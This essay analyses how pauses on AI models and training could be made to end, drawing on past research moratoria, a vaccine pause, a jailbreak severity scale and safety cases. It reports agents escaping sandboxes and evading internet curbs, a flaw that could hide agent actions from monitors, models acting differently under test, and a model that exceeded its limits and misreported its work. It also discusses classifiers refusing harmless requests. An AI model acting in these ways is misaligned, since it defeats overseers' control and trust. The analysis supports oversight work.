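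A test ties the end of the delay to the repair, but the seller may repair only what the test measures. If the test for Fable 5 had covered only the technique that Amazon reported, Anthropic could have passed it without blocking close variations. Keeping part of the test secret makes this harder, but it also makes it harder for a careful seller to prepare. The process stalls when people can't agree on the pass mark or when passing requires perfection.

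A named body can use its judgement when something unexpected turns up. But it may listen mostly to the seller, or its members may never feel safe enough to approve the product. The public will blame them if a product they approved injures people, but seldom for the less visible harm of a long delay. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 by a former White House staff member, argued that the US government had the second problem with AI. It said officials didn't know what would satisfy them, so they would refuse every request for a general release. That was too pessimistic, since GPT-5.6 went on general sale within weeks, though without a published standard.

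Combining the three conditions can offset the weaknesses of each. For example, the delay could end on a fixed date unless a named body publishes the test that the product has failed, and that body could extend the delay only once. The buyer then knows the longest possible wait, and the regulator doesn't have to release a product it knows is faulty.

### Three research moratoria

Scientists have several times agreed, or been forced, to stop a kind of research while somebody worked out how to do it safely.

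| Pause | Length expected at the start | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a meeting early in 1975 | 7 months for most work | Provisional safety rules |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | 60 days | About a year | A declaration by the researchers |
| US funding for riskier virus research, 2014 | None given | 3 years and 2 months | A new review procedure |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The open question was whether such bacteria could escape and spread disease. The letter also called for an international meeting, which set a date for reconsidering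 the pause.

About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Nobody had the evidence to say how dangerous the experiments were, so the group agreed on how much protection each kind needed and which few should not be done yet. Most work could then resume. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976. Some experiments had to wait longer because they required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and Roy Curtiss's team needed about a year to produce a suitable strain.

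The guidelines didn't satisfy people who had taken no part in writing them. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the riskier experiments that the guidelines allowed at Harvard and MIT for three months, then extended the ban. The council let the work proceed in February 1977, after a board of local residents studied the question and recommended a few extra precautions.

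The bird flu pause began after two laboratories had made forms of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days while they explained its benefits and governments discussed how to do it safely. That was long enough for a meeting, but the researchers could not control how fast governments wrote rules, and they extended the pause. The decision that the conditions had been met fell largely to people who wanted to resume the work. The researchers declared the pause over in January 2013, saying that some countries now had suitable rules, though those who depended on American money had to wait for a separate US policy, which came a month later.

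The US government imposed the 2014 pause after accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. The pause stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. About twenty existing projects also stopped, but the NIH later let roughly half of them resume. The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy on which experiments to fund, which it did in December 2017 after a long risk assessment and two rounds of recommendations. Under the new policy, a panel reviewed risky proposals one at a time. In 2019 *Science* reported that the panel had approved two bird flu projects without a public announcement, so outsiders couldn't judge its reasons.

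Each of these pauses ended when people agreed on how to decide which experiments could go ahead, not because somebody had proved the research safe. The 60-day promise was a poor guide to the length of the bird flu pause, because other people were responsible for the work to be done in that time. But three cases can't establish a general rule, and these researchers had no customers waiting for a product. Most also depended on public funders, who could enforce the rules by withholding grants.

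### Ten days without a vaccine

On 13 April 2021, two US health agencies recommended that the country pause its use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Of the about 6.8 million people who had received it, six women had developed rare and dangerous blood clots. Officials said they expected the pause to last days.

An advisory committee met the next day, decided that it didn't know enough to vote, and met again on 23 April. By then doctors alerted by the pause had reported more cases, bringing the total to 15. They had also learned to avoid the usual treatment for clots, which could make these clots worse. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume with a warning, judging that the benefits of the vaccine, which hadn't been changed, outweighed a risk that was now better understood. The agencies ended the pause that day. A year later the regulator restricted the vaccine to a small group of people.

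Sellers often argue that a pause will frighten buyers away for good. The evidence on this one is mixed.

- **Opinion polls.** YouGov found that 52 percent of Americans considered the vaccine safe before the announcement and 37 percent afterwards, while opinions of the other vaccines hardly changed. The health research organization KFF found later that month that about a fifth of unvaccinated adults said the news had changed their minds about vaccination, some of them only about this vaccine. In the same survey, though, the share of all adults who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible was 64 percent, up from 61 percent in March.
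- **Vaccinations.** The daily number peaked at about 3.4 million in the middle of April and had fallen by about a third by early May. The timing makes the pause look guilty, and some commentators blamed it. But Johnson & Johnson had supplied less than 5 percent of the doses, and about half of adults had already had a first dose, so the most eager people were running out. The whole country paused at once, which leaves no group of unaffected states to compare.
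- **An experiment.** Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) randomly gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. People who read openly about its drawbacks were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more than people who read vague reassurance did. The reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated either. The experiment tested ways of describing a vaccine, so it can't say what a real pause would do.

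A seller is therefore right to fear that a pause will turn buyers against the paused product, at least for a while. There is much weaker evidence that a pause turns them against every similar product. Americans who lost confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine could switch to two others that were plentiful by then, so this pause was unusually easy for them to bear.

### Grading a jailbreak

During the Fable 5 dispute, nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. When the model returned, Anthropic proposed four criteria for the common scale it was drafting with other sellers:

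1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
2. Breadth is the number of different attack tasks on which the same technique works.
3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

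In a fuller draft soon afterwards, Anthropic combined the four scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example when nobody can repair the flaw soon, but they may not lower it. This makes it harder for a seller to play down a bad result, though a seller that does its own grading could still assign low scores at the start.

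Assessors measure capability gain against the other tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak now scores zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

A delay based on this scale could therefore end without a repair if comparable tools appeared elsewhere. That is partly reasonable, but a company that released an unprotected model would lower the score of jailbreaks of every rival's model, so the least careful seller could determine when the wait ended for everyone.

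The scale would probably have helped Anthropic in June, because if weaker models could write the same attack, as the company reported, there was little or no capability gain. Under the draft, officials would have to count their worry about variations on the technique towards breadth or use it to justify raising the final level. Even with an agreed score, somebody would have to decide at what level a model should be taken off sale.

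### An argument that the system is safe enough

A safety case is supposed to deal with unknown flaws as well as the known ones that a jailbreak score describes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The seller has to make the argument, so the regulator doesn't have to find a flaw first. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

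On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be in place before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI reviews a written argument that a training run is safe. The argument has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it confines the model, and how it monitors what the model does. The part on training includes checking whether the model recognizes tests and behaves differently during them, which would make test results an unreliable basis for ending a delay. Another staff member then writes a dissent identifying weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders review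 the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the argument, the company is supposed to pause the affected training.

The dissent addresses a known weakness of safety cases, which is that the people who prepare them may assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A critic inside the company may catch such complacency but, as a colleague of the training team, is not an outsider.

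OpenAI had already relied on a safety case that turned out to be wrong. It assumed that a model in training couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September an agent got limited access. Someone acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it was supposed to, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Because the safety case had stated its assumptions in writing, OpenAI could say exactly what had failed.

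A safety case can't settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what is unacceptable. In OpenAI's procedure, its own executives hold the vetoes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic said would end their delays

In August OpenAI said that its largest training run would stay on hold while it studied smaller runs, validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough, so when the run went ahead on 28 August, outsiders could not tell whether the company had met the condition or relaxed it. OpenAI resumed other work piece by piece as it moved that work to more secure systems.

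OpenAI set a more specific condition in September. Before restarting, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and test its defences further. It also permanently abandoned the affected run. During the tests, teams of AI agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This result is useful, but it doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

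OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders who first learned of it then could not have objected in time. A day earlier, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

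OpenAI never set a condition for ending the wait for GPT-6.1 Astra, because it gave up on releasing the model. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model exceeded its limits and was less truthful than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Buyers waiting for Astra would have to accept a different product, though OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

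Anthropic's stated conditions depend on its own judgment. WPXI reported that the company will delay pretraining beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. It will end the release pause when its misuse classifiers reach the standard that Amodei believes more capable models require. Johnson also quotes him as saying that Anthropic limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing. Tech Trenches objects that "Anthropic decides what satisfied means". That fairly describes the announced conditions, although the company has let in outsiders who could challenge its view.

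### Who can check?

Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, with a few exceptions such as its model designs, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Johnson reports that SecureBio and Accenture also have evaluators inside the company. Evaluators from all three could find out whether Anthropic has done the security work it planned for the delay.

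On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people there for four months, studying whether models could secretly act against their developers and whether anybody would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns only from talking to employees until OpenAI confirms it, though it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. According to Mint, METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings from the earlier pilot.

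These evaluators can contradict a company that claims too much, but under the reported terms they can't prolong a delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It names an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the bodies that review and oversee these decisions.

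Outside authority is growing slowly. California's governor signed two laws in September that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. OpenAI has also proposed common thresholds that companies could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and how to pass it, according to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Companies would find those points easier to settle now than when one of them has a finished model waiting for release.

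### How fixed is fixed?

Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI "to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them "very small". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a research group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Lifland is thinking mainly of superintelligent AI, for which a six-week delay would be far too short. A promise to wait "until the risk is very small" could therefore mean almost any length of time unless the parties specify which risk and how small.

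The buyer and outsiders would probably choose to stop the repair at different levels of risk. Suppose that in the invented example, two months of work cuts the chance of harm from 20 percent to 4 percent, and a third month would cut it to 2 percent. The third month would prevent expected harm of 6 (2 percent of 300) but cost the buyer 10, so it isn't worthwhile overall. Outsiders would still want the repair to continue, because they would gain 5.4 and pay nothing. The buyer would save only 0.6 and would want to stop.

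Even a very good safeguard leaves some risk. If a classifier stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The seller also has to notice repeated attempts and close the account, so a buyer should ask how the seller does this as well as what percentage of attempts the classifier stops.

Safeguards also block harmless requests. If 100 of a million requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest will stop 99 attacks and refuse 9,999 harmless requests. If the seller makes it strict enough to catch every attack, but it then wrongly blocks 3 percent of harmless requests, it will stop one more attack and refuse about 20,000 more harmless requests. This may be justified if the last attack could shut down a power grid, but the customers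 whose work it interrupts will see only the refusals.

Anthropic lists what Fable 5 is meant to block, so customers can see some of the limits on their work before they sign up. The classifiers should allow debugging and the repair of known flaws, so a refusal there is probably a mistake. They deliberately block a large fraction of lower-risk security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. They are also meant to block all penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Buyers who want Fable 5 for penetration testing still had to wait after it came back on sale, and Anthropic has given them no date.
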